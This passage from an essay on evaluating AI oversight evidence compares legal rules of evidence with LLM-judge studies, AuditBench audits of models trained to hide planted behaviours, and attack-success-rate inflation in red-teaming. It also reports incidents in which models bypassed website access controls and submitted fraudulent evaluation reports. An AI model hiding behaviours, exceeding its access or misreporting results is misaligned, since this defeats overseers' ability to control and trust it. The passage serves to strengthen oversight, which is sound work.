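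Xu did not complete a planned human review of the labels, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of the evidence. The models also took sides about as often when the evidence was labeled insufficient as when it was labeled conflicting. They seem generally reluctant to withhold a verdict, rather than specifically unable to recognize conflicting evidence.

Judges can also report faults that aren't there because they were given the wrong material. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), of the company Hosho, asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find errors in answers based on source documents. It made 7.5 false accusations per error-free answer with the right source, 12.4 with no source, and 20.9 with an irrelevant source of similar length. It also found more of the real errors with the irrelevant source (76%) than with none (61%), apparently because it flagged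 more of the text. The researchers pooled the complaints from three runs, which inflates all the false-accusation counts.

A second experiment used 632 sentences from news summaries, about half of which contained errors. The likelihood ratios in the last column are calculated from the two rates.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | A flag favours "error" by |
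|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 1.2 to 1 |
| The news article | 84% | 31% | 2.7 to 1 |
| The article and a good human-written summary | 93% | 70% | 1.3 to 1 |

The judge that saw only the summary beats the one that saw the article if hit rate is the only measure. The human-written summary hurt the judge's performance because the judge flagged sentences whose content was missing from that summary, even when the article supported them. But on questions with a single correct answer, showing the judge that answer helped.

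On another set of claims, access to the source document affected the judges' scores much more than the model's price did. Three models whose prices differed by at least a factor of ten scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance.

Acting on false findings can make a system worse. Kumar and colleagues tested how well models follow instructions, and the models' first answers met 84% of the individual requirements. After the models revised their answers using complaints from a judge that hadn't seen the requirements, this fell to 70%. Telling the models to revise without giving them any complaints raised it to 87%, and giving them an exact list of the failures raised it to 90%. Kumar and colleagues had written down 81 testable predictions before their experiments, and only 32 met the thresholds they had set, so their measurements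 are better supported than their theory.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Researchers can train faults into models and use those models as positive controls to test an auditor. In the largest set of such tests, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country. They also trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. Their auditor was an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, and some of its tools came from auditing work by Marks and colleagues (2025).

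With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many varied text openings, and the audited model continues them. Tools that examine the model's internal activity did less well overall, and one of them, meant to steer the model towards honesty, reduced success to 22.3%.

The result depended heavily on how the researchers planted the fault. When they trained models on documents describing the behaviour, the best tool succeeded in over 80% of runs. It helped much less when they used examples of the behaviour instead, and hardly at all when those models also received the stronger training against confessing. A success rate for one kind of planted fault is therefore a poor guide to another kind, let alone to a fault that arose by accident.

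Different search methods also found different faults. The agent did slightly worse overall with Petri, an automated tool run with its standard scenarios, than with ordinary chat. But it identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat, and a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 with chat. An overseer worried about a particular fault therefore needs the success rate for that fault as well as the overall rate.

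The success rates from *AuditBench* don't measure false accusations, because all 56 models have a planted fault. Wrong guesses also carry no penalty. After each investigation the agent lists ten predictions, and the run succeeds if any of them matches the fault. If each successful run contains one matching prediction, about 6% of the predictions are right even with the best tool. The agent would still have to list ten predictions for a model with no planted fault.

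The planted faults need checking too. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 *AuditBench* models against an unmodified control, Qwen3-14B. Only seven showed their planted behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it and clearly more often than the control did. An auditor who reports nothing wrong with one of the other six may deserve some credit. The success rates above come from versions built on Llama 3.3, all of which showed their behaviours more strongly than unmodified Llama 3.3 did.

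*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) did measure false accusations. Its agent had to judge whether someone had retrained a model for harmful or innocent purposes. With all its tools, and a threshold that wrongly accused 1% of the innocent models, it detected 56.2% of the harmful ones. An accusation was therefore about 56 times as likely for a harmful model as for an innocent one, while a clean result was only 2.3 times as likely for an innocent model as for a harmful one. If 1 in 100 retrained models were harmful, only 36% of the accused models would be harmful.

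Allowing 5% false accusations instead of 1% raised the detection rate only from 56.2% to 60.1%, and cut the likelihood ratio of an accusation from 56 to 12. The 56.2% figure may be fragile. When the agent couldn't run its own code, it detected just 4.2% at the 1% threshold but 59.5% at the 5% threshold, which suggests that a few innocent models with high suspicion scores determine the result at 1%.

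### From known answers to contested questions

All these rates come from tasks where someone could tell which findings were false. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, by Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), tries to grade answers without an answer key. Eight models wrote 352 mathematics questions, answered one another's, and looked for errors in the answers. Other models judged each alleged error separately, and people decided when those models disagreed. An answer counted as correct if none of the errors alleged against it was upheld.

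As in the debate protocols, the judge has to check only the disputed step, which suits mathematics. Even GPT-3.5, the worst of the eight models at answering the questions, mostly agreed with the human rulings on alleged errors. But Marro and colleagues stress that surviving criticism doesn't prove an answer correct. Of 3,779 pairs of surviving answers to the same question, 160 contradicted each other, so at least one answer in each of those 160 pairs was wrong. Between the strongest models, at most 0.4% of pairs were contradictory. Comparing answers would also miss any mistake that two models share.

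Marro and colleagues leave open whether the method works for ethics or policy. In a dispute over whether a system is too dangerous to release, both sides may make true points but disagree about how much each one matters. Finding a single flaw doesn't settle that, and nobody has a list of correct verdicts to calculate a hit rate from. Elasky and colleagues likewise say it is a hypothesis that their results extend to less clear-cut tasks. Chang and Geng's findings are a reason for caution, because their results for mathematics and causal reasoning differed so much that one would have been a poor guide to the other, even though both kinds of task had known answers.

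Failing a test with known answers is still a good reason to reject a critic or a judge. A critic that invents requirements for a short program has given the overseer no reason to trust it on a policy question, and a judge that ignores evidence from its own list will probably ignore evidence there too. Passing such a test is a much weaker reason to trust either one. On a contested question, the overseer can at least measure how much the critic's selection affects the verdict, by giving the judge all the evidence in one run and only the critic's selection in another. If the verdict changes a lot even though the judge knows how the critic chose, the judge isn't correcting enough for the selection, whichever verdict is right.

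## What courts do with one-sided evidence

Courts have long had to decide cases on evidence that advocates chose. Common-law countries such as the United States use adversarial procedure, in which each side's lawyers look for evidence and present what helps their client, and the judge or jury does none of the searching. Most of continental Europe, Japan and Latin America use inquisitorial procedure, in which the judge takes an active part in gathering evidence. An overseer uses something like adversarial procedure when it reads a red team's report and then hears the developer's reply, and something like inquisitorial procedure when it designs and runs its own tests.

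The American appeals judge Posner compared inquisitorial and adversarial systems as ways of searching for evidence in *An Economic Approach to the Law of Evidence* (1999). More evidence makes a correct decision more likely, but each new piece usually adds less than the one before, so the search should stop when the next piece would cost more than it is worth. In principle, an inquisitorial judge can stop at that point. But outsiders can't easily tell whether a judge found the facts well, so the judge has little to gain from searching hard. Lawyers who profit from winning do search hard, both for support for their own side and for flaws in the other side's evidence, especially when the stakes are high and the case is close. But the two sides duplicate some of each other's work, and both have reasons to hide information.

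A single investigator may also stop paying attention. Posner imagines an experienced judge who starts a trial believing the odds of guilt are 100 to 1. Evidence that favours innocence by 8 to 1 would still leave the odds at 12.5 to 1, so the judge has little reason to listen closely. Once lawyers realise this, they stop bringing much evidence. The judge's starting odds came from trials with plenty of evidence, so they become less and less accurate. The same could happen to an overseer who has read dozens of red-team reports and expects the next one to be like the others.

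Posner concluded that the American system may be no less efficient than the continental one, but said that most of the evidence needed to compare them did not exist. Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, also found that neither system is better overall. In their model, the adversarial estimate depends on each party's most favourable piece of evidence, while the inquisitorial estimate is the average of a sample. A simplified version shows why the better method depends on how the evidence is distributed. If ten severity scores are drawn at random from an even spread between 0 and 10, the midpoint between the highest and lowest has a standard error of 0.62, compared with 0.91 for the average of all ten. If the scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the average is better, with a standard error of 0.32 compared with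 0.43.

### Experiments on the two procedures

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran the best-known early experiments in the 1970s. In one, either two people presented the facts of a case, as in adversarial procedure, or one person did, as in inquisitorial procedure. Hearing two presenters made the decision makers' initial bias affect their verdicts less.

Thibaut, Walker and their colleagues also found that advocates searched harder for evidence when their client had the weaker case, so the decision makers heard a more balanced set of facts than the case contained. Adversarial procedure can therefore make a one-sided case look close, even when it corrects a listener's bias. Likewise, a developer with a dangerous system has the most reason to search for reassuring results.

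Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues tested accuracy more directly in 2000. In each dispute, one party deserved to lose and knew a hidden fact that would discredit its case. In the adversarial version, the two parties controlled the questioning and the referee stayed passive until the decision. In the inquisitorial version, the referee ran the inquiry and the parties served only as witnesses. When nobody else had any hint of the hidden fact, the inquisitorial version revealed it more often and led to more accurate decisions. When the party that deserved to win had a clue about it, the adversarial version did better.

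Adversarial procedure therefore worked well only when the opponent had some idea what to ask about. An outside red team that has never seen a developer's usage data may have no idea, and the same may be true of a developer that doesn't know how a red team searched.

*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) found that when the decisive fact never came out, inquisitorial referees were more accurate than adversarial ones, who tended to split the disputed amount equally. One theory had predicted that adversarial decision makers would do better in these cases when one party had better information, because they could draw conclusions from a party's failure to prove its claim. The result fits the disclosure games in which students inferred too little from silence.

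Some often-cited research on the two procedures measures satisfaction instead of accuracy. Latour (1978), in *Determinants of Participant and Observer Satisfaction*, tried to explain why defendants and observers in earlier studies had been more satisfied with adversarial procedure. He put 99 male students who believed they were innocent through one of four procedures, while 124 other students observed. People may accept a decision more readily if they like the procedure, but a developer and a red team could both be satisfied with a review that got the answer wrong.

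### Access to the other side's evidence

Before an American trial, each side can demand relevant evidence from the other, a process called discovery. Lawyers can still leave evidence out, but their opponents can then present it. Posner adds that discovery can make searching for evidence cost both sides about the same. Discovery also requires expert witnesses to disclose their evidence before the trial, which gives the other side's experts time to look for mistakes.

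Red teams and developers can agree to exchange this kind of information, but readers of their public reports usually can't demand even the number of attempts.

Prosecutors have a further duty to hand over evidence that favours the defendant, which the US Supreme Court established in *Brady v. Maryland* (1963). Under later rulings this includes evidence that would discredit the government's witnesses, but only if there is a reasonable probability that disclosure would change the outcome. Bull and Watson (2018), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Robust Litigation*, point out that this condition leaves prosecutors some room to withhold favourable evidence. Prosecutors, who want to win, have to judge how much the evidence would help the defendant.

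The closest equivalent for a red team would be a duty to report its failed attacks. It could work better than the *Brady* rule because software can record every attempt, so nobody has to decide which ones matter. Bull and Watson recommend compulsory disclosure when a document is relevant, it is free to produce, and the court can check whether it exists. A log on a test platform run by the overseer would meet all three conditions.

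The *Brady* duty applies to the prosecution, which usually has far more resources than the defendant. In AI testing, the developer is often the side with more resources, so an overseer has at least as much reason to demand unfavourable results from the developer as favourable ones from the red team.

### What courts infer from missing evidence

If a party could easily have produced a piece of evidence and didn't, a court may infer that the evidence was unfavourable to that party. Lawyers call this an adverse inference. Posner thinks adversarial procedure makes such inferences more reliable, because each party has a strong incentive to produce whatever helps it.

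American employment law makes the inference a formal rule. A job applicant who alleges racial discrimination first has to show only that they were qualified and that the employer chose someone of another race. These facts may not make discrimination very probable. But the employer knows why it made its choice, so if it offers no explanation, the applicant wins without a trial. If it offers an innocent reason, the applicant has to cast doubt on that reason.

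The inference can also count against the person bringing the complaint. In a standard example, a bus injures someone on a road where company A owns 51% of the buses and company B owns 49%. The victim sues A and offers only this statistic. Courts would reject the claim, although 51% is more than half. Posner argues that this is because a victim who investigated would normally have found more evidence. The victim may not have investigated, or may have learned that the bus belonged to B and that B had no money to pay damages.

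Suppose an investigation identifies the owner 80% of the time when the bus is A's, and every victim of B's buses hides what they know and sues A. Claims backed only by the statistic would then come from 20% of A's victims and all of B's. The probability that A owned the bus in such a case would be (0.51 × 0.2)/(0.51 × 0.2 + 0.49), or 17%.

An overseer can reason the same way about a red team that describes a shocking failure but doesn't say how many attempts it took. If the team's software counted the attempts, the most likely reason for leaving the number out is that it would make the failure look less serious. The inference is weaker if the team kept no count or had to withhold details for security reasons. Asking for the number is therefore a useful first step, since a refusal to give it is much more informative than its absence from the report.

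Criminal courts limit inferences from silence. American judges tell juries not to infer guilt from a defendant's decision not to testify. Posner doubts that juries obey or that innocent defendants have much to fear from testifying. The rule protects people from being forced to help the state convict them, and that reason doesn't obviously extend to a company's test records.

### Keeping true evidence from the jury

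American judges can exclude relevant evidence under Rule 403 of the Federal Rules of Evidence if the danger that it will mislead, prejudice or waste time substantially outweighs its value. A separate rule usually keeps a defendant's previous crimes from the jury. Posner worries more that jurors will convict on weak proof, because they assume the defendant must be guilty of something, than that such evidence is worthless.

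Courts can instead let jurors hear the evidence and tell them how to use it. Posner thinks courts exaggerate how well such instructions work. If the evidence is convincing or upsetting, telling jurors to ignore it may only draw their attention to it. So an overseer who wants to judge a failure rate without being swayed by one horrifying transcript may need someone else to remove it first.

Excluding evidence can help even if jurors reason perfectly, because their attention is limited. *Information Acquisition and the Exclusion of Evidence in Trials* (Lester, Persico and Visschers, 2012) gives the example of a juror who must decide whether a car was going faster than 50 miles per hour. Any speed from 0 to 100 is equally likely. An easy piece of evidence shows whether the speed was between 0 and 20, and a difficult one shows whether it was between 10 and 50. The juror loses 100 points for a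 wrong decision, 5 for studying the easy piece and 35 for studying the difficult one.

| Evidence the juror studies | Chance of a wrong decision | Expected cost to the juror |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50 |
| Easy piece only | 30% | 35 |
| Difficult piece only | 10% | 45 |
| Both | 0% | 40 |

If the judge admits both pieces of evidence, the juror studies only the easy one and is wrong 30% of the time. If the judge excludes the easy one, the juror studies the difficult one and is wrong 10% of the time. Similarly, a transcript of a successful attack is easier to read than a table of failure rates with an account of the sampling. If a busy committee will read only one of them, it may decide better without the transcript. But Lester and colleagues show that which evidence to exclude depends on all the other evidence in the case, so they favour judicial discretion over fixed rules.

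Bull and Watson make an argument that doesn't depend on limited attention. Suppose someone robbed a store at 10:00 p.m., and the defendant has a video that shows him at a stadium 20 miles away at 9:20. He could have driven to the store in time, but an innocent person is more likely to have such a video than a guilty one. The jury gets two signals from the video. One is that the video exists, which Bull and Watson call its face value. The other is the defendant's decision to show it, which may reveal something he privately knows. A careful criminal, for example, might have walked past the camera to create an alibi.

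The second signal depends on who the jury thinks would show such a video, and the defendant has to guess what the jury thinks. Suppose innocent defendants withhold their videos because they expect the jury to suspect a staged alibi, while guilty defendants show theirs because they expect the jury to take them at face value. If the jury believes only an innocent person would show the video, it will trust the guilty defendants instead of the innocent ones. Everyone has reasoned correctly from beliefs a rational person could hold, but the beliefs don't match.

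A hypothetical example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose half of all defendants are innocent, and the video exists for 60% of the innocent and 30% of the guilty. If every defendant who has the video shows it, seeing it raises the probability of innocence from 50% to 67%. The average squared error of the jury's estimate falls from 0.25 without the video to 0.23 with it. In the mix-up, the error rises to 0.43. That harm is about eight times the gain from the video's face value.

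The mix-up can't happen if the video's face value is strong enough. In the simplest version of the model, the court compares the video's likelihood ratio with the strongest one the defendant's private knowledge could have. This video favours innocence by 2 to 1. If nothing a defendant privately knows could favour guilt by more than that, showing the video always helps him, whatever the jury believes about who shows videos. Every defendant who has such a video will then show it, so the jury can safely take it at face value. If his private knowledge could be stronger, for instance because he knows whether he committed the crime, the video may mislead the jury. Bull and Watson conclude that courts should exclude evidence that is only mildly relevant compared with what the advocate privately knows.

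Bull and Watson apply the model to a Massachusetts case in which a woman fell on a theatre's carpeted stairs. The trial court let her show that two girls had fallen there a few weeks earlier, when the carpet was loose. She had no evidence that it was still loose when she fell, and the appeal court ruled that the jury should not have heard about the girls. In Bull and Watson's simplified version, the earlier accident favours the theatre's liability by 9 to 1. Even evidence this strong could mislead if at least 92% of people who fall on a loose carpet notice that it is loose, because the woman would then know much more than the jury.

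A single finding from a long red-team search seems to easily meet the test for exclusion. In the earlier example with 500 attempts, the finding favoured the conclusion that the system was bad by 1.09 to 1, while the complete log could favour the conclusion that it was acceptable by 490 to 1. The red team knows what is in the log, but the overseer doesn't.

However, excluding evidence is less attractive for red teams than for defendants. In Bull and Watson's model, nobody can verify the advocate's private knowledge, whereas an overseer can often inspect a red team's log. Their argument also depends on the parties being unable to predict how others will interpret the evidence, which is plausible for people in court for the first time. But red teams and regulators may deal with each other for years, and a regulator can publish its rules for interpreting reports. Excluding a finding makes most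 sense when the team can't or won't supply its log.

An overseer can also accept a finding only if other evidence comes with it. Bull and Watson show that a court should sometimes admit two documents together but neither alone. Suppose each document exists 60% of the time if a claim is true and 30% of the time if it is false, independently of the other. The existence of both favours the claim by 4 to 1, but the existence of exactly one favours it by only 1.14 to 1. If the advocate's private knowledge could shift the odds by a factor of three, the court can safely admit the pair but not a single document. An overseer could similarly count a red team's finding only if an independent team reproduces it.

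Courts also exclude some evidence to avoid discouraging good behaviour. After an accident, a plaintiff generally can't use the defendant's later repairs as proof of fault, because that would give defendants a reason to leave hazards in place. Likewise, if an overseer treats a developer's quick fix for a fault that a red team found as an admission that the system was dangerous, developers may become slower to fix faults.

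### Experts hired by one side

A lawyer who needs a supportive expert can keep asking until one agrees. Posner suggests making lawyers disclose every expert they approached, and compares the problem to running twenty statistical tests and reporting only the one that worked. If each expert has an independent 5% chance of supporting a baseless claim, a lawyer who can ask 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding a supporter. If experts support sound claims 60% of the time, support from the first one asked favours the claim by 12 to 1, but support from at least one of the 20 favours it by only 1.6 to 1. If the court learns that the first 19 disagreed with the claim, the evidence is overwhelmingly against it.

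A developer can shop for auditors in the same way, and a campaign group can shop for red teams. An overseer could ask both to name everyone they consulted and explain why some didn't take part. Refusals matter less if the experts were just too busy.

Experts may lean towards the side that pays them, even when nobody selected them for their opinions. In 2013 the psychologist Daniel Murrie and colleagues reported an experiment in which about 100 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists scored the same offenders' files for risk. Some believed the prosecution had hired them, and others believed the defence had. Those who believed they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores. The researchers had chosen the files and decided which side each expert would seem to work for, so the difference can't have come from lawyers selecting the evidence or shopping for favourable experts.

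Telling people to be fair may not remove this bias. Engel and Glockner (2014) describe an experiment in *Role Induced Bias in Court* in which participants investigated alleged cheating at a university, some acting for the university and others for the student. The researchers told all of them to be fair and objective, but their judgements still favoured their assigned side, and their view of the evidence shifted to match.

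For red teams, this bias would affect how serious each result looks, as well as which results the team reports. A complete log of attempts would not correct it if the red team graded the log itself. The overseer could send a sample of outputs to graders who don't know who commissioned the test, then compare their grades with the red team's.

American federal judges can also appoint their own expert, though they rarely do. The usual objection is that a judge can't tell which experts are neutral. Posner proposes borrowing a method from arbitration, in which each party picks an expert and those two experts choose a third. Jurors could then reasonably trust the third expert's conclusion without understanding the details, much as passengers trust that flying is safe. An overseer could use the same method to pick someone to recheck a disputed finding.

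A neutral expert is less helpful in two situations. If the dispute is over a number, such as the size of a loss, weighing two opposing estimates by their plausibility may give a better answer than relying on one neutral expert. If a whole field is divided, it may have no neutral experts. Posner's example is the economics of competition law, where respectable economists start from different assumptions and reliably reach opposite conclusions. Overseers may have the same trouble finding neutral experts on AI risk.

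Concern for their reputation can restrain experts who testify often, because a judge's criticism may come up whenever they testify again. But these experts also want lawyers to keep hiring them. Posner suggests that professional associations keep records of their members' testimony and of any criticism it received. An overseer could keep a similar record of how many of each red team's past findings were confirmed when checked.

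### The burden of proof and the presumption of innocence

In an ordinary American civil case, the plaintiff wins if the claim is more likely true than false. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt, which judges generally put at a probability of 75% to 90% when asked for a number. Posner attributes the higher standard partly to the greater harm of convicting an innocent person and partly to the prosecution's greater resources. The burden of proof affects which side suffers from errors more than it affects the total number of errors.

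The presumption of innocence is a choice about which errors to risk, not an estimate that most defendants are innocent. Posner imagines that prosecutors pick their cases so carefully that only 1% of defendants are innocent, or 100 out of 10,000. If juries acquit 1,000 of the 10,000, at least 900 of those acquitted must be guilty, even if all 100 innocent defendants go free.

An overseer who requires red teams to prove that a system is dangerous will clear some dangerous systems in the same way. A system isn't probably safe just because no one has proved it dangerous. How likely it is to be safe depends on the standard of proof and on which systems come up for review. The overseer should first estimate how likely the system is to be dangerous, then apply a threshold that reflects how much harm each kind of mistake would do. This doesn't require a presumption in the developer's favour.

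Courts also divide claims into parts in a way that could mislead an overseer. American judges tell civil juries to find for the plaintiff if each element of the claim is more likely than not. If a claim has two independent elements with probabilities of 60% and 70%, both pass the test, but the whole claim is only 42% likely to be true. Posner thinks this rarely causes trouble, because the elements are usually related and jurors compare each side's story as a whole. The problem matters more for a forecast that an AI system will cause harm, which may require that the system produces a workable plan, someone wants to use it and no other safeguard stops them.

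### One past event or a rate

A court usually has to decide whether a particular person did a particular thing, whereas an overseer often wants to know how frequently a system will fail. Courts distrust the bus statistic because it describes buses in general, not the one that hit the victim. But someone deciding which bus company needs an inspection needs those general figures.

Some of the reasons for rejecting the bus claim also don't apply to an overseer weighing test results. Posner notes that in 1,000 such cases, always finding against company A would be right 510 times and always rejecting the claim would be right 490 times, and 20 extra correct verdicts would hardly justify 1,000 trials. An overseer with 1,000 test results doesn't need to hold a hearing on each one. But Posner's other objection still applies. If A always pays and B never does, B has little reason to drive carefully.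 Similarly, if a regulator acts only on faults in the most heavily tested system, the other developers have little reason to be careful.

Courts usually keep a defendant's previous crimes from the jury so that it will judge the act in question and not the person. But an overseer who is predicting how a system will behave needs its record of previous failures, along with the number of occasions on which it could have failed. An overseer who doubts a red team's report can also often run the test again, which a court can't do with a crime.

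## What published red-team reports allow an overseer to conclude

Most published red-team reports summarize their results as an attack success rate. This is the share of goals the testers achieved, such as getting help with building a phishing website, rather than the share of individual attacks that worked. It therefore depends heavily on how many attempts the testers made at each goal and how many had to succeed for the goal to count.

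### One failure in 392 tries

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported that its new attack method achieved 89% of goals against a version of Llama 2, an older open model from Meta, while an established method achieved 31%. For the new method, the study collected 392 outputs per goal, picked the one that looked most harmful, and counted the goal as achieved if that output was harmful. For the established method, it used only one output per goal. If a system has a 1% chance of producing a harmful output each time, the chance that at least one of 392 outputs is harmful is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The gap between 89% and 31% therefore can't show which method is better.

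A rate based on many tries also depends on how the failures are spread across requests. Suppose 20 out of 100 requests always get a harmful answer and the other 80 never do. The success rate is 20% whether each request is tried once or 49 times. If every request instead gets a harmful answer one time in five, the rate is still 20% with one try but almost 100% with 49. Chouldechova and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reran part of the study. Under most sampling settings, about 20% of single outputs were harmful, but the share of requests with at least one harmful output in 49 varied a lot between settings.

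One research team sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a small Llama 2 model, 50 times each, without using any attack method. The model gave at least one answer that counted as harmful to 83% of the requests. The requests came from an earlier study that tested 17 attack methods, with about 50 tries per request. The best method scored 88% on this model, and most scored below 60%. That study's baseline, one try at each plain request, scored 31%. The two teams used different graders, so 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable, but much of the attacks' apparent success may have come from the extra tries.

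The chance of at least one failure in 392 tries matters to someone who needs only one working answer and can keep asking without being blocked. The single-try rate is closer to what an ordinary user will experience. An overseer should decide which rate matters, then check that every system in the comparison had the same number of tries.

The goals of the attacks may not be harmful. In some categories, the 160 plain requests already "succeeded" 80% to 94% of the time, and some were innocent questions, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. The study reported that attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time on political requests, despite OpenAI's ban on political uses. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten political requests and judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy in only one case, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed.

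### How the grader changes the rate

Suppose a test takes one output per goal. Let α be the true failure rate, h the share of real failures that the grader catches, and w the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags. On average, the reported rate is

reported rate = h × α + w × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both fail half the time and the grader is right about 80% of each system's outputs, but the reported failure rates are 60% and 46%. These figures imply that the grader catches 90% of the first system's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless outputs, compared with 76% and 16% for the second. The grader's overall accuracy is the same for both systems, so knowing it wouldn't reveal that the reported rates aren't comparable.

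A grader can make more errors on one system than on another. The developers of one attack noted that their graders often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made that mistake with other models. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring the grader's errors separately for each system and each attack method, which few studies do.

An overseer who knows the share of failures a grader catches (h) and the share of harmless outputs it wrongly flags (w) can calculate the true failure rate as (reported rate − w)/(h − w). For rare failures, however, this requires a very precise estimate of w. Suppose a system fails 1% of the time, and the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of harmless outputs. The reported rate will be about 5.9%, and about 85% of the flagged outputs will be harmless. A system that fails a tenth as often will have a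 reported rate of about 5.1%, less than one percentage point lower. If the overseer knows only that w is between 4% and 6%, the first system's true failure rate could be anything from zero to about 2.2%.

Graders also disagree about what harm is. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 papers on red teaming. Only five of them developed their own definition of harm, 23 gave none, and most of the others took one from earlier work or left it to the grader. In one of the review's examples, a model asked to write fake news made up a headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it wasn't true. A grader that looks only for refusal phrases counts this as a successful attack.

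Wan and colleagues ran eight graders from these papers on identical outputs. In one set, two small Llama models each answered the same 520 harmful requests under the same attack, and the first author labelled all 1,040 answers by hand. By these labels, Llama 2 failed on 4.2% of requests and Llama 3 on 5.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI's moderation tool put the rates at 3.5% and 7.7%, which makes Llama 3 look less safe. A classifier from the HarmBench project put them at 4.4% and 1.9%, which makes Llama 3 look safer, although that gap was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The other six graders put the two models within one percentage point of each other.

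The two graders went wrong for different reasons. The moderation tool flagged 34 of Llama 3's answers that were not hand-labelled as failures, and 32 of those were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of Llama 3's 26 labelled failures, and 14 of those were misinformation, such as fake reviews. The table shows results for four of the graders across both models, with the last column calculated from the other two.

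| Grader | Labelled failures caught (of 48) | Other answers flagged | Share of flagged answers that the labels confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 41 | 27 | 60% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 82% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 13 | 45 | 22% |

A different annotator might have labelled some answers differently, and Wan and colleagues don't treat the labels as the truth. The failure rate also depends on the scoring rule. When one grader rated answers from 1 to 5, the failure rate was 4.6% if every score of 3 or more counted as a failure, and 1.3% if only 5s did.

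All eight graders agreed on 928 of the 1,040 answers, but 39 of the 48 labelled failures were among the 112 on which they disagreed. An overseer with little time could run several graders and have people read only the disputed answers. Large differences are also safer to rely on than small ones. When Wan and colleagues tested a second, much stronger attack, every grader ranked it far above the first, although the gap varied from 58 to 91 percentage points.

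Test designers can sometimes avoid relying on a grader's opinion. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) describes computer tasks with planted opportunities to cheat, built so that software can reliably detect when an agent takes one. This works for the planted opportunities, but it doesn't help judge whether a piece of writing is dangerous.

### Rates without counts

An overseer could correct for some of these problems with the counts behind each rate, but developers have seldom published those counts. Kaur reviewed nine disclosures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, dated from 2023 to May 2025, and found only one result with exact counts. None of the disclosures gave enough information to tell how strongly results from related outputs were correlated. Kaur calls the review preliminary, and newer documents may be better.

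Even exact counts can be hard to interpret. In 2023, Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a response worse than a standard refusal on four of 328 test prompts. If each prompt is one trial, the failure rate is 1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and didn't say how many were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count against a prompt, there could have been from four to 20 harmful responses, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. Kaur notes that a claim about real use depends on the rate per response, because users receive responses.

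Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. Companies do report results on alignment benchmarks, but she says it is hard to tell whether training only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### Lists of incidents

Some developers now publish individual cases of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced a voluntary scheme for this in September 2026, along with six reports. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) put the total at 19 a month later. In one case, an internal model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data without permission. This shows that the model could do so and that the controls in place didn't prevent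 it. To estimate how often such incidents happen, an overseer would need to know how many runs OpenAI examined and what share of incidents its monitoring catches.

An overseer can infer little from the list's growth about whether the models were getting worse. Most of the incidents date from May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. It has since extended its monitoring to all its reinforcement learning and evaluation runs, so the list could grow even if the models improve. For example, if a company went from monitoring 10% of its runs to monitoring all of them while its models misbehaved half as often, it would find five times as many incidents.

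*Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in early October that the company would disclose more incidents but that none were as severe as those already public. If a company publishes its worst cases first, an overseer can conclude that the other incidents it knows about are no worse, but can't conclude anything about incidents it hasn't yet discovered. Ten days after the statement was reported, OpenAI had added four more cases, two of which it rated "critical". All four had happened in June, and OpenAI hadn't learned of three of them until August or September.

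OpenAI's own graders also add uncertainty. In the hospital case, an automated grader marked some of the model's responses correct and others incorrect, and didn't consistently flag the behaviour as a problem. In another incident, on October 6, a model used as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its evaluation findings. The true number of incidents could therefore be higher than the published one, and a report written by a model needs checking before anyone adds it to the list.

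Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents that users of AI agents described in public posts. The site labels them "Reports, not verified events". A language model sorted them by type and severity, and rated about 79% negligible or minor and 121 (3.4%) severe. The share of all agents' failures that are severe could be higher or lower, because nobody knows how likely people are to post about failures of each severity. An overseer also can't use the counts to rank agents, because the most widely used agent will tend to attract the most complaints.

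An overseer who compares developers by the incidents they volunteer can also penalise openness and reward the developers that monitor least. OpenAI has 19 public incidents partly because it chose to publish them, and a developer that did not look for incidents would have none.

### Rates over chosen tasks

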